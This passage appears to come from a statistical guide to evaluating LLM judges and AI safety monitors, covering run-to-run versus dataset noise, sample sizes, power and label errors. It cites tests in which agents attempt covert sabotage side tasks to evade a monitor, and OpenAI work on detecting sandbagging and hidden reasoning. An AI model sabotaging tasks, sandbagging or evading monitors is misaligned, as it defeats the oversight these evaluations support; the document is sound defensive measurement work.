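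A simple theoretical model helps to explain these results. Wang assumes that the probability of a correct answer varies between questions according to a beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p, where p is the model's overall accuracy. This distribution is U-shaped. At an accuracy of 50%, the model has less than a 10% chance of being right on about a fifth of the questions and more than a 90% chance on another fifth, with the rest in between. The variance of this distribution is

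B = p(1 − p)/2

The total variance is p(1 − p), so W is also p(1 − p)/2. In this theoretical model, dataset noise and run-to-run noise are equal for one language model's score.

If a second language model has the same probability of success, p, as the first on each question, only run-to-run noise remains in a paired comparison, with a variance of p(1 − p) per question. Real models differ in their strengths, but Wang points out that they learn from similar data by similar methods, so models with similar overall scores tend to succeed on the same questions.

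The theory predicts that the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as the standard error of a single model's score, √(p(1 − p)/N). Wang finds that this prediction is accurate on most benchmarks. But that doesn't confirm the predicted split between the two kinds of noise, because different splits can produce the same total.

The split did change with temperature on CRUXEval, a benchmark on which models reason about what short programs do. In the paired differences, run-to-run noise was larger than dataset noise at a temperature of 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, although the total noise hardly changed.

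An example with two possible answers per question shows how this can happen. Suppose that at a high temperature, model A is right 55% of the time on one question and model B 45% of the time. Their expected scores differ by only 0.1, so most of the difference in any single run is due to chance. At a very low temperature, each model nearly always gives its more likely answer, so A is nearly always right and B nearly always wrong. This disagreement recurs in nearly every run, so it contributes to dataset noise. If A is right 60% of the time on another question and B 55%, lowering the temperature makes both nearly always right, which removes their chance disagreements. Across many questions, the new consistent disagreements can roughly replace the chance disagreements.

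### Repeated scores from judges

All of Wang's data come from tests of whether models answer correctly, and Wang says it is not yet known how far the results apply to other evaluations. Judges, by contrast, assess text that already exists.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, as judges on 29 questions with two answers each. At temperature 1, each judge scored every answer from 1 to 10 in 50 runs. It also compared each question's two answers 50 times, each time choosing the one it considered better.

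Yagubyan reports that 44.7% of the variance in the scores lay within questions, and describes this share as noise from the judges' random generation. That is probably too high for either judge, because their intraclass correlations of 0.58 and 0.77 imply that only 42% and 23% of the variance was between runs. The 44.7% comes from a pooled calculation, which may have counted differences between the judges, or between the two answers to a question, as run-to-run noise. The intraclass correlations imply that variance between items was larger than variance between runs for both judges, though only by a factor of 1.4 for GPT-4o-mini.

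When the judges had to choose the better answer, they went against their own majority verdict about 14% of the time on average. These reversals were concentrated in a minority of questions. The median reversal rate was 4% for GPT-4o-mini and 6% for GPT-4.1-mini, but each judge had eight questions with a rate above 20%. Yagubyan randomised the order of the answers between runs, so answer order may have caused some of the reversals.

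An average reversal rate of 14% can account for a large share of the variance in a two-way choice. If we ignore ties and assume that each answer wins about half the time overall, the total variance is 0.25. Yagubyan divided the questions into 14 stable ones, with an average reversal rate of 2.9%, and 15 unstable ones, with an average of 23.6%. These rates correspond to a within-item variance of at most 0.107, or about 43% of the total.

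*LLM Judges as Raters*, the essay-scoring study mentioned earlier, found much less run-to-run noise. In its main experiment, 12 judges from four providers each scored 977 Portuguese practice essays three times at temperature 0.7, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The table shows how the variance of their scores divides, with differences between essay topics and differences between essays on the same topic combined.

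| Source of variation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between essays that the judges agree on | 14,552 | 60% |
| Differences between essays that are specific to a judge | 3,716 | 15% |
| Differences in average strictness between judges | 4,048 | 17% |
| Differences between runs | 1,877 | 8% |

A single judge's strictness shifts every essay's score by the same amount, so it adds no variance. Both kinds of difference between essays count towards B, which is 18,268 for an average judge. W is 1,877, so dataset noise has nearly ten times the variance of run-to-run noise, and the intraclass correlation is 0.91.

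The same table also gives the noise in a comparison of two judges. If both score the same essays, the differences they agree on cancel. The judge-specific variances remain and add up to 2 × 3,716, or 7,432. The run-to-run variances add up to 3,754. The variance from dataset noise is therefore still twice that from run-to-run noise, instead of ten times.

Judges also differ in consistency. *LLM Judges as Raters* estimates that nine of the twelve need only one run to reach the study's reliability criterion of 0.80. For a single run, reliability here is the same as the intraclass correlation, so B is at least four times W for these nine. The other three, all Amazon Nova models, needed two runs, so their B is between two and four times W. Dataset noise was therefore the larger of the two kinds for every judge on the panel.

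### When the judged response changes too

Developers who use a judge to evaluate another model can rerun the judge on the same response or ask the other model for a new response. Shaik, Gomes and colleagues (2026) did both in *Office Comprehension Benchmark*. Their benchmark includes 120 expert questions about Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. Each question has an average of 45 factual claims that a good response should contain. Three language-model judges check every claim, and the majority decides whether the response contains it.

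The researchers collected three responses to each question from each of three AI systems and graded every response three times. They compared the standard deviations of the overall scores, in percentage points.

| System | Between sets of responses | Between gradings of the same responses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.37 | 0.18 |

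Shaik and colleagues report that variation between responses was 1.6 to 3.1 times variation between gradings. These are ratios of standard deviations, although they label them as variances. The ratios of the variances are about 2.6 to 9.6. Each ratio is imprecise because there were only three sets of responses per system, but all three ratios show more variation between responses than between gradings.

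The spread between gradings is small partly because the score averages over 5,414 claims and partly because the judges have a narrow task. They decide whether a response states a given claim, but don't check the claim against the file. If errors on different claims are independent, a standard deviation of 0.15 points means two gradings of the same response disagree on only about 2% of the claims.

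Neither column includes dataset noise, because the 120 questions stay the same. Nor do the published confidence intervals, such as ±1.1 points for GPT-5.5 Thinking. Dataset noise is probably larger than both kinds of variation in the table. Even if all 5,414 claims were independent, a score of 59% would have a standard error of 0.67 points. Claims about the same question are probably correlated, and with a correlation of 0.1, the design effect would raise the standard error to about 1.6 points, ten times the spread between gradings.

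In a test of a monitor, the agent's transcript takes the place of the response. Rerunning the agent on the same task produces a new transcript and therefore a new item. The office benchmark suggests that new transcripts can add more variation than rerunning the judge, but its judges checked short factual claims. A monitor inferring an agent's intentions from a long transcript might be less consistent.

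A benchmark needs to check its statistical precision separately from the stability of its judges, because even a perfectly stable judge can't make up for a dataset that is too small to rank the models. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) analyses the two separately in its comparison of 39 models on ten German-language datasets for the public sector.

### The condition for dataset noise to dominate

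Much of the apparent conflict disappears once we separate one judge's score from the difference between two judges. With k runs per item, dataset noise is the larger part of the variance of one judge's score if

B > W/k

This requires an intraclass correlation above one half with one run, but only above one sixth with five runs, because averaging removes most of the run-to-run noise.

For the difference between two judges with the same B and W, the condition from the previous section, extended to k runs, is

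B(1 − r) > W/k

Here r is the correlation between the two judges' item means. The next table applies both conditions to the measurements above, with one run per item. Its last column gives the value of r above which run-to-run noise becomes the larger part of the difference between two judges.

| Scores | Intraclass correlation | Run-to-run share of one judge's variance | Correlation above which run-to-run noise dominates the difference |
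|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong, in the beta model | 0.50 | 50% | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, 1 to 10 | 0.58 | 42% | 0.26 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, 1 to 10 | 0.77 | 23% | 0.71 |
| Average essay judge, 0 to 1,000 | 0.91 | 9% | 0.90 |

In the beta model, any positive correlation is enough for run-to-run noise to dominate a paired comparison, which fits Wang's finding that it usually does. The essay judges' item means have an average correlation of about 0.80, below the 0.90 threshold, so dataset noise still dominates a typical comparison between them. More closely related judges can have a higher correlation. For one pair of model versions in *LLM Judges as Raters*, the difference between their scores on an essay had a standard deviation of 47 points, about half of what the variances above imply for a typical pair.

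Storf and colleagues could therefore be right about each monitor's own score even if run-to-run noise dominates some of their comparisons. They tested 15 prompts on each model, and the item means of two prompts that describe scheming in similar terms may well correlate above 0.9. A single run could then rank those two prompts mostly by chance, even though rerunning would barely narrow either prompt's confidence interval.

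### Why the intraclass correlation itself differs

Differences between the sets of items partly explain the large remaining gap in the table between intraclass correlations of 0.58 and 0.91. The intraclass correlation describes a judge on a particular set of items, so the same judge can have a high value on one set and a low value on another.

Yagubyan paired answers of similar, high quality as a stress test. The answers averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, so their scores had little room to differ. The pooled figures imply a standard deviation of about 0.6 points between runs and 0.67 between items. If the judges had scored a mixture of good and bad answers, with a standard deviation of 2 points between items and the same variation between runs, the run-to-run share of the variance would have been 8% instead of 45%.

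Selecting difficult transcripts can have the same effect on a test of a monitor. In the earlier example of 200 harmful transcripts, the intraclass correlation was 0.75. Suppose the developers remove the 144 transcripts that the monitor always flags, because they are too easy. On the remaining 56, the intraclass correlation is 0.30, so run-to-run noise is now the larger part of the variance, even though the monitor's behaviour on each of those transcripts hasn't changed.

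The essay study's variance ratios also depend on its choice of essays, as the paper notes. The researcher sampled the essays based on their human scores, and the essays cover only eight topics. A judge with an intraclass correlation of 0.91 on these essays could have a much lower one on essays from a class of students who all write about equally well.

**Score scale.** As the five harmful transcripts from the first section showed, turning detailed scores into yes/no decisions can lower the intraclass correlation. If scores are normally distributed with intraclass correlation ρ and the threshold is at the median, the intraclass correlation of the decisions is

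(2/π) × arcsin(ρ)

This reduces 0.91 to 0.72, 0.77 to 0.56 and 0.58 to 0.39. GPT-4o-mini's noise would therefore change from mostly dataset noise to mostly run-to-run noise, even though its scores stayed the same. A threshold that flags only a few items would lower the figures further. The calculation is only a guide for Yagubyan's data, because scores that cluster near 10 aren't normally distributed.

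The essay scale also reduces noise by adding up five separate scores for different writing skills, so chance errors in the five can partly cancel. A monitor that gives one whole number from 1 to 10 doesn't have this advantage.

Lowering the temperature can move variance from W to B, as Miller's true-or-false example showed. In Yagubyan's study, setting the temperature to zero reduced the average reversal rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The comparison slightly exaggerates the improvement because it uses 10 runs at temperature zero and 50 at temperature 1. With fewer runs, the observed majority tends to be larger by chance, which lowers the reversal rate. A fair coin would have an average reversal rate of 38% in 10 flips and 44% in 50.

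The cheaper essay judges had a reliability of 0.90 to 1.00 from a single run at temperature zero. But temperature can't explain the main disagreement in this section, because Storf and colleagues reported little run-to-run noise at a temperature of 1, whereas Wang found that this noise dominated most comparisons at temperatures between 0.7 and 1.

On a programming benchmark, each run produces a new solution, and one early mistake can make it fail. A judge reads the same finished text every time, so much of what determines the score it gives stays fixed. This probably helps explain why run-to-run noise makes up about half of one model's variance in Wang's beta model but only 9% of the average essay judge's.

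The difference in score scale explains some of that gap, but probably not all of it. Splitting the essay scores into pass and fail at the median would give an intraclass correlation of about 0.72 and a run-to-run share of about 28%, still well below one half. The comparison is imperfect because the items and models also differ. A monitor falls somewhere between the two cases, because it reads a finished transcript but may have to work out what some code does before it can tell whether the agent did something suspicious.

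**Age and size of the judge.** Weaker judges should be less consistent on items they can't assess. A judge that only guesses has the same chance of being right on every item, so B is zero and all the variance is run-to-run noise. Wang also observes that distilled models, which developers train to imitate other models, tend to give more variable answers than equally accurate models that aren't distilled.

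The judge studies give mixed evidence on whether newer or larger judges are steadier. On Yagubyan's questions, GPT-4.1-mini had a higher intraclass correlation for scores than the older GPT-4o-mini, but it reversed its choices as often at temperature 1 and more often at temperature 0. Among the essay judges, cheap models from Meta and Qwen met the reliability criterion in one run, while the mid-priced Nova Pro needed two. A developer therefore can't assume that an expensive model will have little run-to-run noise on a new set of transcripts.

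## How many items and runs a comparison needs

In the earlier example with 200 harmful transcripts and one run, two monitors had to differ by 4.5 points for a paired comparison to be significant. If one monitor's true positive rate is in fact 4.5 points higher, the test will detect this only about half the time, because the observed difference will fall below 4.5 points as often as above it. Detecting a difference of this size reliably requires a larger test.

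### The sample-size formula

Power is the probability that a test detects a true difference of a given size, and researchers usually aim for 80%. The observed difference varies around the true difference, D, with a standard deviation of one standard error. It has an 80% chance of being higher than D minus 0.84 standard errors. For significance at the 5% level it has to exceed 1.96 standard errors, so 80% power requires

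D = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error

This D is the minimum detectable difference. The standard error of a paired difference is √((B_d + W_d/k)/N), where B_d is the between-item variance of the difference and W_d is the sum of the two monitors' within-item variances. Solving for N gives

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (B_d + W_d/k) / D²

Miller derives the same formula and allows the two models to have different numbers of runs.

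In the worked example, B_d is 0.024 and W_d is 0.08. To detect a difference of 3 points with one run, the developers need 7.85 × 0.104 / 0.03², or about 907 harmful items. With five runs they need 349. Since both monitors score every item, the one-run test takes 1,814 calls and the five-run test takes 3,490. Five runs therefore save 558 transcripts but require 1,676 more calls, about three per transcript saved. They are worthwhile if finding and labelling a harmful transcript costs more than three calls.

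| True difference | Items, 1 run | Items, 5 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 327 | 126 |
| 3 points | 907 | 349 |
| 2 points | 2,041 | 785 |
| 1 point | 8,163 | 3,140 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many items. If the developers have only 200 harmful transcripts, the minimum detectable difference is 6.4 points with one run and 4.0 points with five.

Miller works through a similar case, in which two models' scores have no run-to-run noise, are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and have a correlation of 0.5. Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions, and concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. However, the variance of the difference under these assumptions is 1/12, not the 1/9 that Miller uses, so 727 questions would be enough. The figure of 1,000 is still a reasonable order of magnitude for differences of this size,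 but the worked example shows how much the required number depends on the variances.

Showing that two monitors are practically equal takes slightly more items. If the true difference is zero and the developers want an 80% chance that the 90% interval lies within 3 points of zero, they replace (1.96 + 0.84)² with (1.64 + 1.28)² and need about 990 items with one run or 381 with five.

### Dividing a budget between items and runs

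Let c be the cost of collecting and labelling one item, and r the cost of running the monitor on it once. A test with N items and k runs costs N(c + kr), and the variance of a single monitor's result is (B + W/k)/N. Multiplying the two cancels N:

cost × variance = Bc + Wr + Bkr + Wc/k

The best k makes this product as small as possible. Only the last two terms depend on k. One grows with k and the other shrinks, and their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

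k = √( (c/r) × (W/B) )

If an item costs 20 times as much as a run, the best k for estimating one monitor's true positive rate, with W at 0.04 and B at 0.12, is √(20 × 1/3), or about 3. For the difference between two monitors, where a run scores the item once with each monitor, W_d/B_d is 3.33 and the best k is √(20 × 3.33), or about 8. If the item instead costs 20 times as much as a single call, it costs only ten times as much as a pair of calls, and the best k for the difference falls to about 6.

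The next table shows the cost of detecting a 3-point difference between two monitors with 80% power. One unit is the cost of running both monitors once on a transcript, and obtaining each transcript costs 20 units.

| Runs | Items | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 907 | 19,047 |
| 3 | 442 | 10,166 |
| 5 | 349 | 8,725 |
| 8 | 297 | 8,316 |
| 20 | 245 | 9,800 |

The exact number of runs matters little near the best value. Five runs cost only 5% more than eight, but a single run costs more than twice as much. The number of runs matters less when estimating one monitor's own rate, where three runs save only 9% compared with one.

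Harmful transcripts can take more attempts to produce than developers expect. In the sandboxes that Storf and colleagues used, about half of the agents with a malicious task failed at it, so each usable transcript took about two attempts. When people have to supply the labels, choosing which items to label can save money. *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges*, by Unell, Dullerud and colleagues, tested seven ways of choosing items for human annotation when measuring how well a judge agrees with people. The best result was a 41% improvement in precision over random choice. A test that uses such a method doesn't have a simple random sample, so the formulas in this section need adjustment.

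When labelled items are already available, adding one requires only the calls needed to score it. This makes c zero, so the formula gives a k of zero, which in practice means running each item once and using as many items as possible. For an average, this works because W/(Nk) stays the same however the developers divide a fixed number of calls, while B/N falls as N grows. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) also finds this constant component, but the noise in its metric has a quadratic component too, which repeated calls reduce.

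Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, compared ways of using the same number of calls on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Asking each question three times gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as those of a pilot-based plan that sampled new questions first. This is roughly what the formula predicts. Three repeats leave a third as many questions, so if the repeats add almost no information, the error should be √3, or about 1.7, times as large. Once all 200 questions were in use, the plan used further calls to try different wordings of the prompt. When the total number of calls was larger, its error was about half that of asking every question once with one wording.

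With a fixed benchmark, by contrast, the tester can only add runs. Under this constraint, Indeed compared two ways of prompting five small models on MMLU-Pro, and the intraclass correlations for the differences ranged from about 0 to 0.89. At 0.89, five runs hardly narrowed the interval, while at 0.02 they cut its width by more than half. If new questions had been available at 20 times the cost of a run, the best number of runs per question would have been between one and two at a correlation of 0.89 and about 31 at 0.02. Indeed's advice to start with three or five runs is sensible because that is enough to estimate the intraclass correlation, and the developers can then decide whether to add more.

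### Planning for AUROC and low false positive rates

When two monitors' AUROCs have similar standard errors, the standard error of the difference is the standard error of one AUROC multiplied by √(2(1 − r)), where r is the correlation between the two AUROC estimates across repeated samples of items. With 500 items per class and an AUROC of 0.85, the Hanley-McNeil shortcut gives a standard error of 0.0123 for one monitor. If r is 0.6, the standard error of the difference is 0.011, and the minimum detectable difference is 2.8 times that, or about 0.03.

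| Items per class | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.6 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.109 | 0.069 | 0.034 |
| 500 | 0.049 | 0.031 | 0.015 |
| 2,000 | 0.024 | 0.015 | 0.008 |

The developers can estimate r from a pilot by running the paired bootstrap and correlating the two monitors' AUROCs over the resamples. The value of r depends on the number of runs, because run-to-run noise makes the two estimates less correlated. Suppose a quarter of each estimate's variance comes from run-to-run noise and r is 0.6 with one run. With five runs, the variance of each AUROC falls by 20% and the covariance stays the same. The variance of the difference therefore halves, and the minimum detectable difference falls from 0.031 to 0.022.

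Comparisons at a strict threshold need far more items, mainly benign ones. With 500 items per class, the earlier monitor with an AUROC of 0.95 had a standard error of 0.070 for its true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%. If two such monitors have a correlation of 0.6, the smallest difference the developers can detect is about 18 points. Raising the number of benign items to 5,000 lowers this to about 8 points with no extra harmful transcripts. Ordinary agent work is usually easier to collect than verified sabotage, so adding benign items is often the most practical improvement.

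### Where the figure of 1,000 transcripts comes from

Storf and colleagues ran a pre-study to choose the size of their synthetic sets. They generated larger pools of transcripts and tested representative monitors on subsets of increasing size, tracking the partial AUROC and its bootstrap interval. The ranking of the prompts stabilized at about 1,000 transcripts, half of them harmful, and larger subsets changed the scores and the ranking only slightly.

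This is a good way to check whether a set is large enough for a particular group of candidates, but the number doesn't carry over to other groups because it depends on how far apart the candidates were. The intervals that Storf and colleagues report for their test transcripts imply a standard error in partial AUROC of roughly 0.013 to 0.028 with 1,000 transcripts, depending on the monitor. If the correlation between two monitors is 0.7, 1,000 transcripts would be enough to detect a difference of 0.03 to 0.06.

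Some of their differences were much larger than that. For the open model Kimi K2.6, choosing the best prompt raised the partial AUROC by 0.19 over the untuned baseline, a difference large enough to detect with even a small set. The two monitors they selected on different synthetic sets differed by only 0.013 on the test transcripts. Under the same assumptions, detecting a true difference of that size would take between 5,000 and 22,000 transcripts. Developers who refine a good prompt are usually looking for differences this small.

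A ranking can also look stable too early if it is checked on growing subsets that each include the previous one. Scores on 900 and 1,000 transcripts will be similar because 900 of the transcripts are the same. Comparing the rankings on two separate sets of 1,000 transcripts would be a stricter check.

The number of transcripts needed also depends on the metric. A threshold that 1% of benign transcripts exceed depends on far fewer of them than the partial AUROC does. The set would need 10,000 benign transcripts for 100 to exceed that threshold.

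Other evaluations of monitors are smaller. METR, a research organisation that measures the capabilities of AI systems, published early results from one called SHUSHCAST in January 2026. SHUSHCAST has six main tasks and nine side tasks. An agent works on a main task while trying to complete a side task, such as installing a vulnerable software package, without the monitor noticing. METR sets each monitor's threshold to give a 5% false positive rate on runs in which the agent does only the main task.

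| Evaluation | Benign transcripts | Highest false positive rate considered | Benign transcripts within that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storf and colleagues, test set | 3,750 | 20% | 750 |
| Pramod and colleagues, decomposition attacks | 525 | 10% | 52 |
| METR | 120 | 5% | 6 |

METR chose a 5% false-alarm rate partly because a lower rate would have required many more benign runs, and it describes the resulting threshold as noisy. With the threshold fixed, its bootstrap intervals for the share of side tasks that go uncaught are at most about 10 percentage points wide. When METR selects the threshold again in each resample, the widest intervals grow to about 50 points. Six false alarms in 120 independent runs are compatible with a true rate from 2% to 11%. Since those runs come from only six main tasks, the real uncertainty is probably larger, and METR notes that its bootstrap doesn't account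 for the choice of tasks. The results are good enough to distinguish weak monitors from strong ones, which was the main aim, but not to choose between two similar prompts.

A test with a yes-or-no outcome can need fewer items than a comparison. *AltRA-Test* (2026) proposes a statistical test of whether a judge can stand in for human annotators. Across 20 datasets, judges that passed with 300 items had usually passed with about 100, although the test statistic kept changing. The paper therefore recommends at least 100 items to decide whether a judge passes, and more to compare judges.

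### When more items stop helping

So far, the developers have compared monitors against known labels. People also commonly use judges to grade the answers of several AI systems and find out which is best. Adding items can't remove all the error in such a comparison if different judges favour different systems.

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, divides the error in a system's average score into four parts:

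system-by-item/n_i + system-by-judge/n_j + three-way/(n_i × n_j) + run/(n_i × n_j × n_r)

Each name stands for a variance, and n_i, n_j and n_r are the numbers of items, judges and runs. The system-by-item part arises because systems differ in which items they do well on. The system-by-judge part arises because some judges consistently prefer certain systems, such as those that write long answers. The three-way part arises when a judge prefers a system only on certain items. If a judge is equally strict with every system, its strictness adds no variance because it cancels in the comparison.

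With one judge and unlimited items, every part vanishes except the system-by-judge variance, because n_i doesn't appear in it. Anand measures reliability as the share of the variance between measured scores that comes from real differences between systems. With a single judge, it can't rise above

system variance / (system variance + system-by-judge variance)

To measure this ceiling, Anand had nine judges score answers from about 40 systems on a scale of 0 to 5, three times each. The questions came from three public benchmarks and a set of items Anand had selected because systems' scores on them differed widely. The table shows the ceilings for all nine judges and for the six current ones. The other three were a deliberately weak judge, an older model, and a copy of one judge reached through a different provider.

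| Items | Ceiling, nine judges | Ceiling, six current judges |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Selected items | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.79 | 0.92 |

A reliability of 0.8 is conventionally considered adequate. None of the ceilings reaches 0.8 with all nine judges, and with the six current judges only MT-Bench falls just short, at 0.798. Anand rightly treats the six-judge result as the main one, since few people would choose a judge they knew to be weak.

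Adding judges helps more when the target reliability is close to the maximum a single judge can reach. With MT-Bench's own instructions, which include reference answers for some questions, two judges on 30 items reach a reliability of 0.75, the same as one judge on 77 items. This modestly reduces the number of calls per system, from 77 to 60. Three judges on 30 items reach 0.78, which a single judge would need 209 items to match. A single judge cannot reach 0.80 with any number of items.

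The scoring method mattered more than the number of judges. When the judges chose the better of two answers instead of scoring each one, the ceiling rose to 0.986, with an interval of 0.93 to 1.00 from only 11 systems. In this format, a system's win rate was 8.6 points higher when its answer came first. Running every comparison in both orders balances out this bias.

Anand also reports minimum detectable differences, but calculates them as 1.96 standard errors, which corresponds to 50% power. On MT-Bench, with one run of one judge from the nine-judge panel, the minimum is 0.63 points for 30 items and 0.54 for all 80. At 80% power, these would be about 0.90 and 0.77. All 17 improvements on MT-Bench that Anand found in published papers were smaller than the 50%-power figures, although those papers used other judges and often better instructions.

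Disagreement between judges counts as error only if the claim is meant to hold for other judges. For a company that has settled on one judge, more items reduce the error towards zero. Messing notes that intervals allowing for new judges are too wide when the target is a fixed panel, and cover that target 99% to 100% of the time.

A labelled test of monitors doesn't use a judge to score them, but its environments can affect a comparison in the same way. One prompt may be better at spotting sabotage in cloud configurations and another at spotting leaked emails. Suppose the true difference between two monitors has a standard deviation of 0.05 across environments. With five environments, the standard error for environments in general can't fall below 0.05/√5, or 0.022, so the developers could at best detect differences above about 0.06.

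### Planning a comparison

Developers should start planning a comparison by choosing the smallest difference that would change their decision. If the new monitor costs twice as much to run, for example, they might switch only for a gain of at least 3 points. They shouldn't base this threshold on the difference observed in a pilot, because that difference can be far from the true one. With 100 harmful items and five runs, as in the worked example, an observed difference has a standard error of 2 points, so a true gain of 3 points could easily appear as 0 or 6.

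The pilot is for estimating variances. About 100 items of each class and three to five runs of each monitor are a reasonable start. If the items come in groups, the developers should draw whole groups, as Miller recommends. They should also check that the repeated runs are separate, because in Anand's study a cache initially returned stored responses for 99.8% of the repeated calls.

The developers subtract one monitor's pilot score from the other's on every item in every run. They estimate W_d and B_d from these differences by the method described earlier for a single monitor, including the subtraction of W_d/k. With 100 items, the estimated variance of the differences can easily be wrong by 20%, because most items show almost no difference and a few show a large one. The required N is proportional to this variance, so it makes sense to plan for about a quarter more items than the formula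 gives.

The developers can then calculate the best k from the costs, round it to a convenient number and solve for N. If the transcripts come in groups, they multiply N by the design effect for the differences. If they plan to test many monitors, they replace 1.96 with a stricter critical value. This is about 3.25 for 44 comparisons with a Bonferroni correction, which more than doubles N. For a claim about a very low false positive rate, the rule of three sets a separate minimum sample size. If the required sample exceeds their budget, they can accept a larger minimum detectable difference or decide not to run the test.

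Before the main test, developers should write down the metric, the rule for choosing thresholds, N, k, the unit they will resample, and how they will handle unreadable answers. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) is a good example. It fixed 102 items, the judges' settings, a random order of calls and the analysis before any calls were made, and ran the analysis once. It treats the intervals from an earlier study by the same team as merely descriptive, partly because the rule for invalid answers was chosen after the results were seen. In making a similar distinction, Indeed says that a test meant to settle a question should use a single k chosen beforehand.

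Fixing N in advance also prevents the common mistake of adding items until the difference becomes significant. If two monitors perform equally well and the developers check at five evenly spaced points, stopping at the first significant result, they will find a false difference about 14% of the time instead of 5%. Developers can include the pilot items in the final test if they used them only to estimate variances, but they should leave those items out if they changed a prompt after looking at the pilot results. Such changes can have a larger effect than the difference a test is meant to detect. Indeed's pilot led to a new prompt wording that raised accuracy on the mathematics questions by 4 to 5 points on average.

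The report should give the paired difference and its interval, N for each class, the number of groups, k, both variances and the minimum detectable difference. In Anand's audit of published papers with judged comparisons, only about one in five reported whether the evaluation had been repeated. In the worked example, the developers might report that the new prompt caught 1.2 percentage points more of the 349 harmful transcripts over five runs, with an interval from −0.9 to 3.3, and that the test had an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point gain. Readers can then see that the result is compatible with both no improvement and one large enough to justify the switch.

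## Errors that the intervals do not include

A bootstrap interval shows how much a result would vary with a different random sample of items from the same source. Anything that stays the same in every resample adds nothing to the interval's width. In most tests of monitors, the labels, the source of the transcripts, the prompt and the model version all stay the same, and any of them can cause an error larger than the whole interval.

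### Varying what the resamples hold fixed

A few wrong labels can badly distort a low false positive rate. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of harmful transcripts and 1% of benign ones, but 10 of the 500 transcripts labelled benign actually contain sabotage. The monitor will flag about 9 of those 10 and about 5 of the other 490, so its measured false positive rate will be about 2.8%. With 5,000 transcripts and the same share of wrong labels, the interval would be narrower but still centred on about 2.8%.

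To measure this error, developers have to vary the labels. A second person can label a random sample of the transcripts without seeing the original labels or the monitor's scores, and the developers can then calculate the metric with each set of labels. Rechecking only the transcripts on which the monitor and the label disagree can raise the monitor's measured performance but not lower it, because this misses the transcripts on which both are wrong.

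In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues found that wrong labels caused many of the apparent errors in OpenAI's tests of monitors. In two sabotage tests, the monitors often flagged agents that had attempted a malicious task and failed. Under the labels, these flags counted as false positives, so the researchers filtered the test data. In all but one of the tests that label a transcript by its outcome, every apparent miss they found seemed to be a labelling mistake. This is encouraging, but checking apparent misses can't reveal sabotage that the monitor missed and that was also mislabelled as benign.

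Human labels also depend on how researchers collect them. According to *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), researchers who evaluate generated text agree little on what counts as a human judgement or how to obtain one. It may therefore be worth varying the labellers' instructions as well as the labellers.

Test items can differ from the transcripts a monitor reads in deployment. Guan and colleagues did not set their thresholds on production traffic, and they expect fewer false alarms there than in their tests. To measure this gap, developers can label a random sample of deployment traffic, or collect transcripts from several sources and resample whole sources. Neither method covers kinds of traffic that don't exist yet.

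The choice of prompt adds uncertainty only if the claim goes beyond the tested prompt. At Indeed, rewording the prompt alone raised accuracy by 4 to 5 points. A researcher who claims that a model makes a good monitor would therefore have to write several prompts that word the same instructions differently, run each on the same items, and treat the prompts like the readers in a radiology study.

No one can resample a model version that hasn't been released, but developers can keep their labelled items, rerun them whenever the version changes, and make a paired comparison between the old and new scores. This needs no new human labels, and Fiedler (2026) notes in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that guides for practitioners already recommend it. Because providers sometimes update models without notice, it is also sensible to rerun a fixed subset every week or so.

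### Labels that are themselves estimates

Some labels are estimates with their own sampling error. In one type of OpenAI test, a monitor must tell from a model's written reasoning whether something in the prompt, such as a hint added to a multiple-choice question, influenced its answer. Researchers can't observe the influence directly, so they run the model 30 times with the hint and 30 times without it, and compare how often it picks the hinted answer.

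Guan and colleagues give an example in which the model picks the hinted answer 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it. The hint raises the rate by 60 percentage points, so it accounts for at least 0.60/0.85, or 71%, of the hinted answers given when the hint is present. A monitor that reports an influence in at least 71% of those answers gets a true positive rate of 1, and a monitor that reports it less often gets a proportionally lower rate.

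If the hint has no effect, the monitor has nothing to detect and the question should be dropped. The researchers originally dropped every question whose estimated effect was zero or negative. But if the model picks the hinted answer 25% of the time both with and without the hint, 30 runs of each give an estimated effect with a standard error of 11 points. About 44% of questions with no effect would then show a positive effect by chance and be kept. A monitor that correctly reports that the hint had no influence on such a question gets a true positive rate of zero on it.

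*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this made it look, wrongly, as if a model had begun to hide its reasoning late in a training run. The monitor's score had fallen on a test of whether it notices sandbagging, in which a model deliberately answers badly. The score fell because the prompt had almost stopped affecting the model's answers, so most of the questions still counted were there by chance. The researchers' reading of the transcripts supported this explanation.

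Their new filter keeps a question only if its estimated effect exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To avoid overstating the effects, they use a random 60% of the runs for the filter and the other 40% for the score, similar to how Bürger and colleagues used separate samples. From about training step 600 onwards, fewer than 10% of the questions passed the filter. This is too few to report a score under OpenAI's rules, so the apparent drop disappeared.

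The filter also removes some real effects. It uses only 18 runs per condition, so at a base rate of 25%, a question with a true effect of 30 points passes about half the time. A small upward bias remains because the researchers still drop a question if the runs reserved for scoring show no positive effect.

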